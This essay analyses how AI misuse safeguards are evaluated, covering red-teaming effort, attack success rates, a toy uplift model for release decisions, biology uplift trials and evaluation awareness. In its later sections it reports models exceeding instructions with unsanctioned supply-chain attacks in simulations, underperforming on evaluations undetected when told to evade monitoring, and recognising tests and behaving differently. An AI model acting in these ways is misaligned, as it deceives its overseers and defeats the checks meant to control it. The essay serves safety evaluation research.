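The effort an attack takes bears more directly on an attacker's decision than a success rate does, but it is harder to measure reliably. The Institute reports its first comparison as the time an expert red-teamer took. This was ten minutes for the first model and seven hours for the second, a ratio of 42. If one person attacked each model, and the chance of finding a working attack was constant throughout each search, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or from about 1.1 to 1,600. The times alone would then barely show that the second model was harder to attack.

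Real searches probably vary less than this, and the second model required a new attack, which is separate evidence that it was better protected. Still, "40 times" is a rough estimate based on very few observations. It would be much more reliable if several people attacked each model.

When several people test a safeguard, evaluators have to choose how to combine their times. Suppose five people attack the folding assistant and four succeed after 3, 5, 8 and 20 hours, while the fifth gives up after 40. The median is 8 hours, but the mean is unknown because 40 hours is only a lower limit for the fifth person. If attackers share what they find, the shortest time, 3 hours, may matter most, since anyone could copy the attack within minutes of its publication.

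A team's fastest time depends partly on its size. If each tester would need 10 hours on average, and the chance of success per minute is constant, the fastest of ten independent testers would need about one hour on average. A report that gives only the fastest time should therefore include the number of testers.

A tester who has already broken one version of the assistant may break the next version faster because of what they learned, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is. Using a new tester avoids this but introduces a difference in skill. Timing also has to end at the same point for both systems, e.g. when an attack has obtained working guides for 90% of the figures. If the grader counts useless guides as working, timing will end too early.

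### From effort to a release decision

A developer still has to decide how many hours are enough. In their example safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant, Clymer and colleagues do this by converting the effort needed to evade safeguards into an estimate of expected harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this approach as one possible way to use test results in deployment decisions.

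Threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to obtain the requested information, using any wording and order they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards) and plots the number of requests each person gets fulfilled against the hours they spent evading safeguards. An attack success rate (ASR) with a fixed number of attempts is roughly a single point on this curve.

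To keep the test moving, the developer does not ban the red-teamers' accounts. Instead, it tells them when it would have done so and adds the time they would have needed to regain access. A separate team estimates that time, and experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

The next step is the "uplift model". For each scenario, the expected harm per year is

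R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The curve p(t) differs between a world without the assistant, one with an unprotected assistant and one with the protected assistant. Safeguards slow the attacker down. If an unprotected user makes Q requests per day, and evading safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r) days, then

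p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold set in advance.

In an invented example, 100 people a year try to fold a forbidden figure, and each success counts as one unit of damage. Half of them give up after 30 days and half after 90. A user of the assistant without safeguards makes one request per day. If evading the safeguards adds two days to each request, a user can do as much in 90 days with the protected assistant as in 30 days with the unprotected one.

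| Scenario | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 5% | 3 |
| Unprotected assistant | 10% | 40% | 25 |
| Protected, two extra days per request | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Protected, half an extra day per request | 6% | 25% | 15.5 |

The uplift is 3 successes a year with the stronger safeguards and 12.5 with the weaker ones. If the threshold is 5, whether the developer can release the assistant depends on the red team's result, but also on the guess that 100 people a year will try. If 300 people tried, the uplift with the stronger safeguards would be 9, and the developer would have to hold the assistant back.

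Most of the inputs are guesses like this. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances without AI. They also use capability tests to help estimate the curve for the unprotected assistant and the rate of requests, but the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Only E(r) comes from attacks on the safeguards, and the developer has to extrapolate it beyond the hours that the red team worked.

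Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its six assumptions are false, although a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attackers keep making the same requests in the same order, however long each one takes. Taken literally, this assumption can produce an absurd negative uplift. If evasion took nine extra days per request, 90 days with the protected assistant would be worth only nine days with the unprotected one, and the chance of success would be below 2%, whereas people without any assistant succeed 5% of the time. A real attacker would use books instead, so the protected curve should never fall below the curve for no assistant.

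Under the safety case, red-teamers keep attacking the assistant after release, and the developer promises to correct any deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. In a simulation with example parameters, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and the paper does not resolve those cases.

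The argument also depends on the red team being better than the attackers it represents. The hypothetical developer hires people for their record of evading safeguards, pays them for success and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. An automated attacker needs no such incentives, but its results are measured in queries and computing costs. Someone would have to convert these into the time a novice would need, including the time to find or build the tool.

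Although the model relies on guesses, it is useful for finding out which inputs affect the decision. If the decision is the same for any plausible number of attempts, there is no need to agree on that number. If the decision changes when evasion takes one day per request instead of two, more red-teaming is worth paying for.

### What developers reported in September 2026

Developers' reports tend to give success or refusal rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if both models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, but OpenAI chose the attacks and ran the test itself.

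The figure is also a refusal rate, so some of the remaining 8.5% of responses may be useless to an attacker. OpenAI presents the result as an improvement in the model itself, but the deployed product also has classifiers and account monitoring, so an attacker may face more obstacles than this test included. The result would be far more impressive if the test allowed many attempts per request than if it allowed only one.

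OpenAI's safety overview describes regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work, and new rounds of automated red-teaming with the company's latest internal attackers. The new rounds are better evidence of how Astra would withstand unfamiliar attacks, particularly if the attackers adapted to Astra and Astra had not been trained on their output. The International Network likewise advises keeping tuning data separate from evaluation data.

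OpenAI also says that it can make refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Testers could therefore get different success rates from the same model depending on whether they use ordinary or flagged accounts. Both rates would be correct, so testers have to specify in the threat model which kind of account the attacker has.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, shows even more clearly why evaluators need to name the configuration they tested. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available for general use and has additional protections in high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. An ASR for "the model" would therefore be ambiguous. Running the same attacks on both versions would show how much the additional safeguards contribute. This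 comparison would be similar to NIST's suggestion to test a model with and without safeguards.

Under the UK Institute's guidance, third parties should collect some of the evidence or assess the evidence the developer collects. OpenAI says Astra's jailbreak testing was both internal and external. External testing is most convincing when outsiders choose the attacks, control the grading and can publish unfavourable results. The equivalent for grading would be a sample of replies labelled by people outside the company, with the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates for each model.

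Independent tests of other properties can't replace tests of misuse safeguards. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is important evidence about what the model does without authorisation, but it doesn't show how easily a user could obtain forbidden help. A model could refuse nearly every malicious request and still exceed its instructions on a legitimate task.

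### The case for measuring uplift

Even an independent test of this kind would examine only the model's reply. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a person could use it. The exercises also rarely include a baseline, such as what the same person could achieve with a search engine.

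They propose experiments with at least three conditions: people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure is the ratio

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. The AI-only condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. Participants do safe proxy tasks, and researchers have to show that performance on one task predicts performance on similar ones.

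The ratio is easy to understand but does not show the absolute risk. An increase from 0.01% to 0.05% and one from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5. The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U, where nobody succeeds unaided, as a sign that the system has given people a new ability. But an infinite U can also occur by chance. If 5% of novices would succeed unaided, a control group of 20 would contain no successes about 36% of the time.

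Their statistical advice suits safety better than the usual practice. Because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, they want a trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If a trial finds no significant difference, they ask for an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a stated size.

### Large gains on paper, small gains in the laboratory

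*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five harmless tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received the objectives but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

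Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices much less successful or more than twice as successful.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size could easily have detected a fivefold uplift, though, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. A trial would need more than 500 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

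Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

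Studies that assess only written answers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and computer tasks, and the AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols.

| Study | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology questions and computer tasks | Accuracy of about 17%, against 5% |
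| AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success (interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% success, against 6.6% |

The studies used different people, tasks and models, so the table does not prove that the laboratory explains the difference in results. But that explanation fits what Hong and colleagues observed. Models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. A red-team grader could have marked many of the models' incorrect answers as successful attacks.

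Results differ on whether using AI more helps. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the amount of AI use did not predict success in cell culture. The AI Security Institute reports that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Participants chose how much to use the models, so neither comparison is randomised. Motivated people may both ask more questions and do better work.

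The laboratory trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its models date from mid-2025 and are all now more than a year old. They include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

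### What these trials say about safeguards

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers and had no group with a fully protected assistant, so the 5.2% is not evidence that safeguards work. At most, the trial suggests that blocking every answer from these models would have made little difference to how many of these novices completed the core tasks. This finding can't be extended to phishing messages, malicious code or other cases where the text itself causes the harm.

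Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing safeguards, but their evidence supports less than they claim. They write in the abstract that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite safeguards, but in the body of the paper this figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty. That is weaker evidence than a report of little difficulty, especially if many of the benchmark questions looked like ordinary science and never triggered a safeguard. The researchers also conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations, but supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with unprotected models.

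A trial of safeguards would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the protected assistant and one with the unprotected assistant. The difference between the last two groups would show how much misuse the safeguards prevent. The trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, or about 1,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 10% to 5%. Recruiting that many people is probably unrealistic for eight weeks of laboratory work, but it might be feasible for short computer tasks.

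Most routine testing will therefore have to be automated. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a limit. A developer could try to predict uplift from attack success rates in the same way, but would first need trials that vary the safeguards. With only a few trials, any such prediction would be highly speculative.

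### Models that recognise a test

All of these automated tests assume that a system treats testers as it treats other users. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it assessed the model's "evaluation awareness", or whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's conclusion in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so.

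Measures of evaluation awareness sometimes disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did, but another tool gave the opposite result, and Anthropic believed that tool was wrong. A developer cannot correct an ASR for evaluation awareness without a reliable measure of it.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that reasoned about deliberately underperforming, and found none. But in a few cases, models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search relied on models' written reasoning, so it could not detect changes in behaviour that the reasoning did not reveal.

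By September 2026 there was stronger evidence that models can underperform on evaluations without being detected. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could do this when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so without being told. It still weakens the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which has to show that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025 they supported this partly by saying that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Their other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause harm, does not depend on whether models can fake good behaviour.

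Suppose the folding assistant recognises half of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of them, but answers 20% of the others with a guide. The measured ASR is then 10%. The rate in use is 20% if the assistant never mistakes a real attacker for a tester and the recognised prompts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the others.

The error may be smaller in red-teaming than in other tests because real attacks also look contrived. If the assistant refuses anything that resembles a red-team prompt, it may refuse real attackers for the same reason, and the 10% would be about right. The error could also be in the opposite direction, if the assistant complies more readily when it treats a request as an exercise with no real consequences. The error depends on whether the test contains clues that real attacks lack, such as well-known benchmark prompts or invented company names.

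Agents that can explore their surroundings have many more clues. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent it had placed in an isolated test environment identified the Institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

Testers can check whether an assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending the same attacks twice, once with an added clue that they come from a test and once without. If the clue lowers the attacks' success rate from 20% to 10%, the assistant's behaviour depends on it. If nothing changes, the assistant may have recognised both versions as tests. A better comparison would have the developer replay conversations from confirmed misuse alongside invented attacks with the same goals. Outside testers would need the developer's help, because only the developer has those conversations.
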